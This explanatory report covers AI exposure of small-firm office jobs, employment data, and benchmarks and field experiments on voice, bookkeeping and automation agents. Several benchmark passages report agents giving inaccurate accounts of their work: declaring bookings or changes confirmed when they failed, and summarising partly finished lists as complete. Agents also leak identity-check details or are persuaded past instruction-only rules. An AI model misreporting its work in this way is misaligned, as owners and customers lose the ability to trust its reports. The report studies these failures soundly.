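Liability can stop people from using AI for a task it could do. GPT-4 gave the full rating of 1 to authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, a task done in medical and dental offices. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could in theory speed up this task, but they had not seen Claude doing it. They list legal constraints and the need for a person to check the result among the general reasons why people use AI for less than it can do.

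Some newer ratings do account for physical presence. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) scores a task 0 if more than half of it is physical or requires meeting people in person. But it scores each task separately, and a dental receptionist may answer the phone, take a coat and notice that a patient looks unwell within the same two minutes. Software could answer the phone, but the practice would still need somebody at the desk.

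For that paper, AI models also rated the O*NET tasks using recent news, research and descriptions of working conditions. Far fewer tasks needed extra software than in the 2023 ratings, since newer AI agents can use a browser and office programs by themselves. A larger share of tasks scored 0, which the paper attributes to the evidence making the models more cautious. On 200 tasks where the evidence had changed the rating, five annotators preferred the new rating in 70.1% of cases and the old one in 24.3%. The annotators came from the research group, but they couldn't see which rating was which.

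A subtler problem is that the task list describes how people work today. If the heating firm moves its customers to online booking, most of the calls disappear, and it no longer matters how well a voice agent could have answered them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' first criticism of exposure scores is that important technologies often change the whole process and make some of the old tasks unnecessary.

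The exposure scores are limited even as a guide to who will use AI. Edlich and Slok cite a national survey by Bick and colleagues in which existing exposure measures explained only about half of the variation in adoption between workers. Individual characteristics accounted for much of the rest. In a firm of five, whether anyone in the office uses AI can depend on one person's habits.

### Employment since 2022

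Between 2022 and 2024, employment fell in six of the eight occupations in the table, while it rose by an average of 1.5% across the 321 occupations that Edlich and Slok matched. Office work did worse than most other work, but the occupations with higher exposure scores didn't consistently have larger falls. Bill collectors, with a score of 0.30, had the largest fall. Billing clerks, who have the lowest score, had a slightly larger fall than customer service representatives, who have the highest. Marketing specialists have the second-highest score, and their employment grew by 7.8%.

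Other office jobs don't fit a clear pattern either. Employment of switchboard operators (0.39) fell by 24.7%, which may be due more to phone menus and mobile phones than to language models. Employment of medical secretaries (0.36) grew by 21.7%, even though their job resembles a receptionist's in many ways. Demand for medical care is a more likely cause of that growth than AI, and a dental practice would see similar demand at its front desk.

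Edlich and Slok compared employment in occupations with exposure scores of at least 0.5 with employment in the rest, before and after 2023, using data from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so the result can't rule out large losses.

Edlich and Slok did find that real wages grew 6.7% more slowly in highly exposed occupations, and they argue that employers are taking the gains from AI through lower pay growth instead of fewer jobs. That conclusion is shaky because only 11 occupations met the 0.5 cutoff for high exposure, and the effect shrank when they changed the cutoff. It was 1.9% at 0.4, and 1.7% and no longer statistically significant at 0.6. All eight office occupations in the table also had faster real pay growth between 2022 and 2024 than the 0.4% average.

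The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects only slightly slower growth for more exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that its growth forecasts for 2024 to 2034 were 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points on their measure of observed exposure. The 51-point gap between billing clerks and customer service representatives corresponds to about three percentage points less growth over ten years for the more exposed job. The Eloundou ratings alone had no such relationship with the forecasts.

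Agreement with a forecast is weak support because, as Massenkoff and McCrory note, the government's occupational forecasts have predicted little better than extending past trends would. They also cite an earlier attempt to rate jobs, which found that roughly a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

Unemployment rates show a similar pattern. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the rate for workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations has moved much like the rate for workers with no exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a gap of about one percentage point, so they would have seen a severe shock but might have missed a slow decline. Their data also wouldn't show cuts in hours, which are common in small firms. If the heating company cut its office worker from 24 hours a week to 12, she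 would still have a job, and neither the unemployment rate nor the number of employees would change.

### Young workers and hiring

The strongest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary of the paper, employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16% among workers aged 22 to 25, mainly because firms hired fewer people rather than because more people left.

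Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. About 2% of young workers start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate has stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release is 14% below its 2022 level, a drop that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such drop.

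If AI is the cause, this is what never hiring office staff would look like in the data. But there are several rival explanations:

- Hiring fell too early. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022 and were already declining before ChatGPT appeared, as Palagashvili told the Senate subcommittee.
- Young workers also fared worse in groups with little exposure to AI, which points to a weaker economy for newcomers in general.
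- Payroll records don't include the self-employed. A young bookkeeper who sets up alone disappears from ADP's data without having lost any work.
- Some young people may have stayed in the jobs they had, taken different jobs or gone back to school.

The timing of the decline is good evidence that AI didn't start it, but doesn't rule out that AI has contributed since. The tools also changed greatly over the four years of data. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be more informative than comparing occupations.

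Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* links AI use to Danish administrative records of workers and workplaces. It is a more direct test of AI's effects than the American studies because it measures what happened where people used the tools. Palagashvili cites it as finding little effect on earnings or hours at workplaces that had adopted AI, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the Danish effects at less than 1%. The study doesn't show that Danish employers were unable to cut hours, and a technology can take years to change how an office is organised.

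Demand for freelance work has changed faster than office employment. On online labour platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. A small firm that buys web pages or newsletters from a freelancer can stop ordering them without dismissing anyone or reorganising the office, so its spending on outside services may fall well before its payroll does.

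This evidence does not show whether small employers behave differently from large ones. Massenkoff and McCrory compare occupations and age groups, and Edlich and Slok split their results by pay and by the size of the occupation, but neither paper separates a receptionist in a two-dentist practice from one in a hospital. Firms mostly report that their headcount is unchanged. A national average could hide opposite movements, for example if large companies were cutting call-centre staff while small firms kept the one person who does all their office work. It could also hide a fall in small firms, because official job counts cover employees and leave out an owner who takes over the bookkeeping with an AI tool.

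## How AI tools carry out office tasks, and how they score in tests

Exposure scores rate what kind of work AI could do, while benchmarks measure how often a particular tool gets it right. Benchmark results are easier to understand with some idea of how a tool gets from a phone call to a diary entry, or from a receipt to the month's profit figure.

### A phone call, step by step

Suppose a customer rings the heating firm at six in the evening because her boiler is making a banging noise. Most voice agents are cascades, in which separate models each do one part of the call. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, describe how a cascade works. At the heating firm, the steps would be:

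1. Software on the line judges when the customer has finished speaking. If she pauses halfway through her address, it may split one sentence into two messages.
2. A speech recognition model turns the audio into text. If it writes "50 Mill Lane" instead of "15 Mill Lane", every later step uses the wrong address.
3. A language model reads the text along with the firm's written instructions and a list of tools, such as one that searches the diary and one that books a visit. It either asks the customer another question or sends a tool a request with the details filled in.
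4. The diary software carries out the request and returns a result, which may be an error because the slot has gone.
5. The language model turns the result into a sentence, and a speech synthesis model reads it aloud.

Escalation is typically one more tool the model can use. The firm's instructions may require a transfer whenever a caller reports smelling gas, but the model still has to recognise the situation and choose the transfer, and it can fail to do so just as it can book the wrong day.

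Other voice agents use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *VAmoS Bench* that this can shorten the delay before each reply and preserve information in the voice that a transcript loses. A cascade is easier to control, because a developer can replace one part without changing the rest.

Choosing the right tool is now easier for language models than using it correctly. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a caller who wants a courier company to move a delivery. Speech recognition gets one digit of the tracking number wrong, and the language model picks the correct tool but passes on the wrong number. It also sends the request before the caller has agreed to the new date, gets an error back, and tells the caller that everything is confirmed. A test that checked only the choice of tool would count this call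 as a success. In their test of seven language models, six chose the right tool at rates within 6.4 points of one another, but the overall scores of those six varied by 24.4 points. Most of the difference came from wrong details, actions in the wrong order, broken rules and what the models told the caller.

Voice systems can also fail to act on a caller's tone of voice, which matters when a call needs escalating. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four speech-to-speech systems play an emergency dispatcher ringing back after a dropped call. The caller cried while insisting that nothing was wrong, and all four systems ended the call as routine in all five attempts. Three of the four could reliably tell that the speaker was distressed when asked directly, but they didn't act on it during the call. Adding an instruction to consider how the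 caller sounded made almost no difference in this scenario. In another scenario, a stricter version of the instruction led most of the systems to stop a bank transfer that a frightened caller had authorised.

These were small experiments with synthetic voices. A cascade would do no better, because it loses the tone when it transcribes the speech. The words alone tell the agent enough when a customer says she smells gas, but not when an elderly customer who has had no heating for two days says in a shaking voice that there is no hurry.

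### How often voice agents finish the job

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran VAmoS Energy, the most demanding recent test of whole phone calls, on 14 voice agents in September 2026. An AI model plays customers of an electricity company who call about their bills. Each of the 100 tasks contains two to four requests. In one task, the caller asks whether she has paperless billing, then asks the agent to turn it on once she has confirmed the email address. The agent has to check the caller's identity, use 16 tools connected to working billing and loan software, and follow a policy based on Pennsylvania's rules for household utilities.

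A call counts as completed only if the agent stays out of the account until the identity check succeeds, makes exactly the right changes, and meets the task's other requirements, such as reading the email address aloud before acting on it. Another AI model checks the transcript and the record of tool use against a list of specific facts. Each agent tried each task three times, for a total of 4,200 calls. Meyer and colleagues then removed 402 calls in which the simulated caller, the checker or the platform had gone wrong.

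The best of the 14 agents completed 44.7% of its calls and the worst 17.3%. The overall rate was 29.1%, but it varied widely by type of call.

| Calls in VAmoS Energy | Completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Two requests | 56.3% |
| Three requests | 34.9% |
| Four requests | 23.8% |
| No background noise | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Background speech disrupted calls far more than background noise did. With a television on, nine of the 14 agents completed fewer than 5% of their calls. They mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or stopped mid-reply when it started. The television was quiet, its sound energy set at 0.3% of a reference level for speech. Part of the problem was configuration. The researchers had left noise reduction off in at least two of the set-ups, and a supplier could probably do better. But people often ring a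 heating firm from their living room, and an owner comparing voice agents can test this by ringing each one with the television on.

The overall completion rates would be a poor forecast for a small firm, because Meyer and colleagues chose the tasks to be hard. They combined 112 single requests into 2,008 longer calls, then used trial runs to pick 100 combinations that agents were likely to fail. Only six of the 100 have two requests, and 64 have four. The researchers all work for Veris AI, which builds simulations of this kind and gains if buyers conclude that voice agents need more testing. Their choice of tasks therefore deserves close scrutiny, though they report the selection openly and publish the agents' code.

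The trial runs are closer to the calls a small firm gets. The reference agent succeeded on 94 of the 112 single requests, or 84%. A customer who rings the heating firm usually wants one thing, so a failure rate of about 16% is a fairer starting point than 71%. Even 16% is more than three times the error rate at which the voice agent stopped saving the heating firm money. Some of those failures would cost a business nothing, since a call can fail because the agent left out a figure the customer didn't need. But finding the right technician for a boiler fault takes judgement about skills and travel that a billing line doesn't require.

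The earlier VAmoS Bench used simpler calls about lost and stolen bank cards, with no background noise and usually one request. The best of its 11 agents completed 71% of calls, and the worst completed 43%. Across all 11, agents completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of calls that needed several dependent steps. The two tests differ in subject, tools and agents, so the drop from 71% to 44.7% doesn't measure the effect of harder calls alone.

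Rankings changed considerably between the tests. The agent that came first in VAmoS Bench was built with Pipecat, an open-source framework, and ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and cheaper language model. A Pipecat agent with the same language model came last in VAmoS Energy. The three leaders in the newer test, Grok Voice, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live 1, all use recent speech-to-speech models. Six of the 14 agents still ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%, so the software around the model also matters. A small firm usually buys a finished product and may never learn which model it uses.

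Price is a minor obstacle. The three leading agents cost about 20 cents a call, or around $40 a month for the heating firm's 200 calls, before telephone and hosting charges.

#### Rules in the software and rules in the instructions

In VAmoS Energy, agents followed the identity-check rule on 99.0% of calls but made the right account changes on only 54.8%. The software enforced the identity rule. The account tools blocked every request until the check had succeeded, so agents had little chance to break the rule. Most other rules existed only in the agents' written instructions.

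VAmoS Bench shows that agents can fail to follow a rule that exists only in their instructions. The bank's policy told agents to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, agents handled the call correctly in one case out of 33. Similarly, if a heating firm only instructs its agent not to double-book, a persuasive customer could talk the agent into it. If the calendar software blocks a second job in the same slot, the customer can't.

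Privacy was another weak point for agents in VAmoS Bench, and it matters more to a dental practice or an accounting office than to a plumber. Agents were good at refusing callers who claimed to be bank employees or branch managers, but much worse at withholding details. When a caller who had failed the identity check tried to find out which answer was wrong, agents handled 13 of 33 calls correctly. An impostor who learns that the name was right and the phone number wrong knows which detail he still needs to find.

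### Callers who accept a wrong result

The simulated callers in VAmoS Energy also judged whether they had got what they wanted. They declared success on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) had failed the check. A caller can hear the agent say that it has recorded her payment, but she can't see whether it recorded the right amount, or any amount.

The real figure for human customers could be higher or lower. The simulated caller is a model following a brief, and a person might ask for a reference number or notice hesitation. Some of the failures also involved steps that wouldn't matter to a customer, such as a quotation given in the wrong order. But a person could make the same mistake as the simulated caller, because a customer on the phone has only the agent's words to go on. If the heating firm's agent says it has booked a visit but hasn't, she may not find out until nobody arrives.

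Three tasks that every agent failed show how a false answer can come from a source that looks reliable. The customer had paid her bill, but an instalment on her payment plan was overdue. The agents' account tool reported only the bill, so they told her that she owed nothing. They didn't check another tool that would have shown the overdue instalment. The heating firm would have the same problem if its voice agent could see the invoicing program but not the records of the finance company that lends customers money for new boilers.

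Agents less often made statements that directly contradicted what they did. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 1,290 failed checks in VAmoS Bench and, counting conservatively, found at least 27 clear cases (2.1%), spread over 10 of the 11 agents. One agent told the caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but it had only ordered a card.

Agents that work in writing make confident mistakes as well. In one task from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the agent had to look up when three employees' contracts end and file an alert listing only those that expire before a certain date. It found all three dates, recovered from an error while creating the alert, and gave a fluent answer, but its reasoning was wrong and nothing in the wording showed it. An owner who reads only the agent's summary of the day's calls would miss errors like these. Comparing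 the recordings with the diary would catch them, but would take longer.

### A receipt, step by step

A bookkeeping tool does most of its work without any conversation. For example, a technician might buy a pump, leave the receipt in the van, and later photograph it.

The tool first extracts the supplier, date, tax and total from the picture. Benchmarks usually score this step with the F1 measure, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of the document's values that the tool found. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on business documents, one service scored 86.8% at a cost of one cent a page, and a more thorough version of it scored 95.6% at about eight cents. For a small firm processing a few hundred documents, the second version costs perhaps $20 more a month.

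A tool that scores 95.6% for single values will get a smaller share of whole documents completely right. If a supplier's bill has ten values and each has a 95.6% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 64% of the time. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), which uses more unusual documents, reports both kinds of result. One service scored 92.7% for individual values and 56% for perfect extraction. A pump receipt is simpler than most of these documents, but it may be creased or dirty.

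Next, the tool assigns the purchase to an account by comparing the supplier and description with the firm's list of accounts and with earlier purchases. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a test in which general AI models, outsourced accountants and Digits' own software sorted the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, with a panel of accountants supplying the correct answers. The best general models beat the outsourced accountants. Digits sells automated bookkeeping, so the result needs some caution, but AI tools generally sort transactions well in other tests too. Any method that works from the receipt alone will still have trouble with the pump, so a good tool would text the technician to ask what it was for.

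The tool then looks for a matching line on the bank statement. An identical amount two days after the purchase is easy to match. A combined card deposit is harder because the tool has to work out which invoices add up to it. This step can catch errors because the bank's record is independent of the firm's. If the tool has misread $46 as $64, for example, it won't find a matching $64 payment on the statement.

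At the end of the month, the tool makes adjustments that no receipt shows. If the firm paid $12,000 in January for a year's insurance, the tool assigns $1,000 to each month. It also estimates bills that haven't arrived, looks for odd figures, and closes the period. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a large-company system that divides this work among many specialised agents, including one each for estimated costs, unusual patterns, and mismatches between deliveries and invoices. A small firm would buy all of it in one subscription. The vendor of Toot, a British service in private testing, promises that it will fetch invoices from the owner's email, assign them to accounts, match them to the bank and close the month while the owner reviews its warnings, though this is the vendor's description rather than a test result.

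### How models score on bookkeeping

*AccountingBench*, published by the AI company Penrose in 2025, was an early attempt to test the whole process. Models had to close the books of one real software company, month after month, and Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's. The AI models failed the test, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The month-by-month design makes the test useful because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening ones, so a mistake in January is still in the books in June unless somebody finds it.

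The models in that test are now old, and their successors get very different results on two newer benchmarks. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) has 101 short tasks, such as recording a bill for brochures or working out a bank reconciliation from three given figures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Gemini 4 model tied for the best score, passing 91.1%. In an earlier round, the best score was 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*.

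*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer tasks. Accountants wrote 160 tasks, set at month-end in ten invented companies. Each task gives the model a short request like one a manager might send, and the model has to find the relevant files, 7.5 on average, among the company's spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria.

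| | DualEntry | APEX-Accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Short request with the figures supplied | Month-end request, with several files to find |
| Best average result | 91.1% of tasks passed | 56.4% of grading criteria met |
| Best rate of passing on every attempt | 86.1% of tasks, over three attempts | 2.6% of tasks, over eight attempts |
| Who ran it | A company that sells accounting software | Mercor, an AI testing company, with Ramp, which sells finance software |

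Much of the gap comes from how the two sets of tasks were put together. Benchek and colleagues built APEX-Accounting only from material on which three leading models had already scored badly, so a low average was part of the design. DualEntry's questions contain most of the information the model needs, and a score of 0.8 out of 1 counts as a pass on most of them. Its tasks resemble the easier half of a bookkeeper's monthly work, such as a $450 payment to an office supplies shop, while APEX-Accounting's resemble the harder half.

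Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models and found that none came from using a tool incorrectly. The models mostly found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. One treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the charity wasn't yet allowed to spend. Another model, working on a law firm's accounts, confirmed that two balances agreed at zero but missed $23,500 of legal fees recorded in the wrong place. It had not opened the document that explained how to treat the fees. A model keeping a heating firm's books might similarly record a deposit for a new boiler as income in March when the installation is in May.

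The models scored worse on consistency than on average quality. Each model attempted every task eight times. The most successful one got 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% right every time, so an owner can't tell from one good month whether the next will be good. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer on any attempt.

A larger budget raises only some models' scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a limit of $1 a task, because it ran out of budget before finishing, and 55.2% with a limit of $50. At the higher limit it spent about $32 on each attempt, more than the heating firm pays for an hour of its office worker's time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 spent about $5 an attempt at the $50 limit and scored within four points of Claude Fable 5.

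Both tests leave out things a small firm needs. APEX-Accounting excludes tax work and any task in which the model would have to ask a person something, although Benchek and colleagues say that staff accountants constantly have to know when to ask. Handling the pump receipt takes that skill, because a text to the technician would solve it. DualEntry's categories contain only 12 or 13 tasks each, so one task moves a category score by about eight points. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro's 100% on bank reconciliation and Gemini 4 Argon's 75% is three tasks.

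### Chasing invoices and drafting marketing

To chase an unpaid invoice, a tool checks the list of open invoices for overdue ones and looks for a payment in the bank records. It then writes a reminder in a tone that suits the age of the debt, sends it and reads the reply. If the customer promises to pay on Friday, the tool puts the date in the diary. If the customer complains about the repair, it should pass the complaint to the owner. A language model can write the letter easily, but the lookup can go wrong. If a customer paid last week and the bookkeeping tool hasn't matched the payment to the invoice, the reminder will ask for money the customer has already paid. Models in DualEntry's test also differ most on accounts receivable, which covers customers' invoices and payments, with scores from 33.3% to 91.7%.

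Marketing tools usually start from a brief, such as a boiler service offer for October, and the firm's earlier posts. The model drafts a post or an email, the owner edits it, and other software publishes it at a set time. This is augmentation because the owner approves the draft before it is published. A tool that also chooses the customers and sends the email has automated the job, and a mistake in the customer list then matters more than an awkward sentence.

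*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests work of this kind, which moves information between programs. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to check a spreadsheet to see which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a message saying which one goes ahead. Agents are graded only on whether the right information ended up in the right programs, with no credit for partly finished work. The test doesn't measure whether a marketing email would persuade anyone to book a boiler service.

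In April 2026, every model scored below 10% on an earlier version of AutomationBench. The best score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is now 56.3%, at $1.69 a task. The two versions aren't exactly comparable, but a rise of that size within a year means that any benchmark figure from early 2026 understates current tools. APEX-Accounting's July results also understate them, by a smaller margin. The best scores by department are 68% in marketing, 65% in finance and 46% in customer support. The lower score in customer support is consistent with the difficulties voice agents have with customers.

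As with the voice tests, the creators added misleading records and rules that override one another to easy tasks until models struggled. They also tested simple tasks with explicit instructions, and even a small, cheap model completed 97% of those. The work of a firm with one calendar and one customer list is much closer to these simple tasks than the work of a company with 47 applications.

When the April models failed, they usually reported success, doing so in 72% of failures for one leading model and 91% for another. They often worked through part of a list, such as eight of twelve emails, and then wrote a summary as if they had finished. For the heating firm, that could mean four customers never hear that their annual service is due, while the tool reports that all reminders went out.

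### How small errors add up

If every step in a process has to be right, the chances of success at each step multiply. A tool that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of finishing a 50-step job without an error.

| Each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

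The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Meyer and colleagues used the same rule to choose their hard phone calls, predicting the success of a long call by multiplying the success rates of its requests. The predicted success rate for the 100 chosen tasks averaged 27%, close to the 29.1% that the 14 agents achieved, although the researchers meant the rule to rank tasks, not to forecast results.

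Agents can do worse on calls with several requests than their success rate on single requests would predict. In the trial runs, the reference agent succeeded on 84% of single requests, which multiplies out to about 50% for four requests in one call, but it succeeded on only 25% of those calls. The combinations it tried may have contained harder requests than average. The requests probably also interfered with each other, since agents sometimes forgot to carry out a confirmed action once the caller moved on to her next question.

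For bookkeeping, the 36% figure can be misleading, because much of a month's work consists of entries that don't depend on each other. If a tool records each of fifty receipts with 98% accuracy, it gets one wrong on average, and that error doesn't affect the other 49. The chance of a perfect month is still 36%, but a single parking ticket in the wrong account does little harm. Errors do more damage in information that later work relies on, such as an opening balance, a customer's address, or a rule that the tool applies to every future purchase from a supplier.

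A person who corrects errors between steps makes a long job more likely to finish without mistakes, and the gain depends almost entirely on how many errors that person can see. If the owner or the outside bookkeeper finds and fixes nine errors out of ten as they occur, 98% accuracy per step effectively becomes 99.8%, and the chance of a clean 50-step job rises from 36% to about 90%. If they find and fix only half, it rises to 61%.

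Some errors are easy to find by checking an independent record. For example, comparing the books with the bank statement will reveal a missing payment or a duplicated bill. But if a pump purchase is recorded in the wrong account, the books will still match the statement because the amount paid is the same. An owner who checks only that the books balance will approve that mistake every month, and the bookkeeper who prepares the tax return may find it a year later.

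Software can do part of this checking. *FinBalance* (2026) tested models on drawing up a balance sheet from several documents and compared ways of helping them. Optional checking tools did little. The only help that clearly improved the balance sheet was requiring the models to revise their work in response to errors reported by the ledger. A small firm can therefore choose accounting software that prevents a month from being closed with unexplained differences, instead of relying on the AI tool to look for them.

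Errors also have to be corrected in time. An owner who reviews the day's bookings every evening can catch a visit entered for the wrong Thursday and ring the customer before anyone sets off. That review won't help a caller at six o'clock whose leaking boiler the agent has booked for next week. Only transferring her to a person during the call would help, and the tests provide little evidence of how reliably agents do that. No task in VAmoS Energy required a transfer, but agents still transferred 4.1% of calm callers and 7.6% of angry ones.

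## Field experiments on single office functions

Field experiments test AI tools on real customers, unlike benchmarks. Researchers have run them on customer service, debt collection and online selling, mostly inside very large companies. The tools were often old by the time the results appeared. A well-known study of bookkeeping is only partly experimental, and there are almost no field experiments on scheduling.

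### Customer service with an assistant

The best-known result on AI in customer service comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied technical support workers who served business customers and were given an assistant built on a GPT model. They resolved more problems per hour, and the less skilled and less experienced workers gained most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale and found that customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average.

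In a four-week experiment in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents who answered customers by text chat on its shopping site Taobao. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before.

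The gain is small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would have cut chat time by 4.1%. If the measured and estimated savings both carried over to the heating firm's 40 monthly phone hours, the office worker would save 26 minutes a month by using suggestions as often as the agents did, and about 1.6 hours by using them every time. At $25 an hour, 1.6 hours is worth $41.

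The effect varied widely between agents. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings. Among the fifth with the highest, ratings fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. The best agents seem to have used the time they saved to handle more chats at once, which left each customer waiting longer. An office worker who answers one telephone can't do that, so the assistant probably wouldn't harm her work in the same way. But if she has been there for years, it probably wouldn't help her much either, because most of the benefit went to agents who were still bad at the job. It would help most while a temp covers her holiday.

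### Customer service with an AI agent

Alibaba later tested an AI agent that came closer to replacing workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Software sent chats that followed a standard pattern to the agent, which talked to the customer and carried out the steps itself. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent's chats and handled the rest as usual, while the 345 in the control group handled every chat themselves.

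Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the agent. Those chats became about 15% shorter, and their customer ratings fell by 0.41 points. (The paper gives 16.8%, a difference in logarithms that converts to about 15%.) The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days didn't change significantly in the main analysis, but it rose significantly when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day.

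The workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because workers with fewer routine chats to type switched away from the difficult ones less often. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2% and ratings didn't change significantly. Saving 3.2% of the heating firm's phone hours would free about an hour and a quarter a month.

The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone. A person took over the rest, either because monitoring software raised an alarm or because the supervisor decided to step in. The next table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that control workers handled from start to finish.

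| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

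Lengths are converted from logarithms in the same way as before.

Escalation worked for technical problems. The chats took longer than those a person handled throughout, but customers were just as satisfied and just as likely to have their problem solved. Escalation mostly failed with upset customers, and Wang and colleagues give two connected reasons.

The handover came too late in the emotional cases. Workers wrote about 65% of the exchanges in the technical cases but only 43% in the emotional ones, which implies, very roughly, that customers went through three rounds of messages with the agent before a technical handover and nearly seven before an emotional one. A customer whose refund needs a step the agent can't perform loses little by waiting three rounds, but one who has explained the same thing seven times has a second complaint, about the repetition, that the worker can't fix.

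The workers also tried less hard. After taking over from the agent, they sent an average of 8.9 messages to upset customers and 10.0 to those with technical problems. They asked fewer questions and proposed fewer solutions, though they were just as sympathetic. Wang and colleagues think the workers had concluded that these customers were beyond saving. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, while their pay for chats taken over from the agent seems to have depended on volume alone.

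The figures for upset customers probably overstate the damage, because the experiment randomly assigned workers, not types of chat. Wang and colleagues matched each chat to a similar one on twelve characteristics, but none of these shows whether the customer would have been angry with a person too. Customers selected because they were annoyed will give lower ratings than customers selected because they had the same kind of order. Supervisors who stepped in early did better than the software, but this may be partly because they picked chats that could still be saved.

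For a small firm, the timing of the handover matters more than the averages. An owner can set a voice agent to transfer callers after the second failed attempt, before they sound angry. The owner would also try harder than a Taobao worker on piece rates, because the customer is their own. But Alibaba always had a supervisor at a screen when the alarm came, while the person who would take over at the heating firm may be busy repairing a boiler.

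The agent could take only a small share of chats because it dated from 2024, and a current one would surely take more. Phone calls remain harder than text. Even in September 2026, the best voice agent tested by Meyer and colleagues completed only 44.7% of a deliberately difficult set of calls. Customers gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute the ratings to the way the agent communicated. Alibaba can withstand a drop of 0.86 points on a few thousand chats, but a dental practice that gets its new patients from online reviews may not.

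### Bookkeeping

*Human + AI in Accounting*, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, is the most often cited study of bookkeeping. It combines three kinds of evidence, which press reports tend to merge. Its abstract and the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* together show which kind of evidence each result comes from.

| Part of the study | Who took part | Comparison | Result |
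|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 277 accountants, describing three consecutive working weeks | Users of generative AI against non-users | 55% more clients supported a week, 21% more billable hours, 8.5% of working time moved away from data entry |
| Company records | 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one supplier's AI accounting software | More use of AI against less | Books closed 7.5 days sooner, ledgers 12% more detailed |
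| Pilot experiment | Accountants doing set tasks | With AI or without, by chance | Preliminary findings on the effect of AI errors |

In all three parts AI assisted an accountant. None tested a business that had the software and no accountant.

The 55% figure is the most widely quoted, and it is easy to misread. According to CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025), the number of different clients didn't differ significantly between AI users and non-users. Most likely, accountants who used AI dealt with the same clients in more weeks, or more often. This could still be worth money to a small accounting office, because the same clients would buy more advice, but it doesn't mean that one accountant can serve as many clients as one and a half accountants could without AI.

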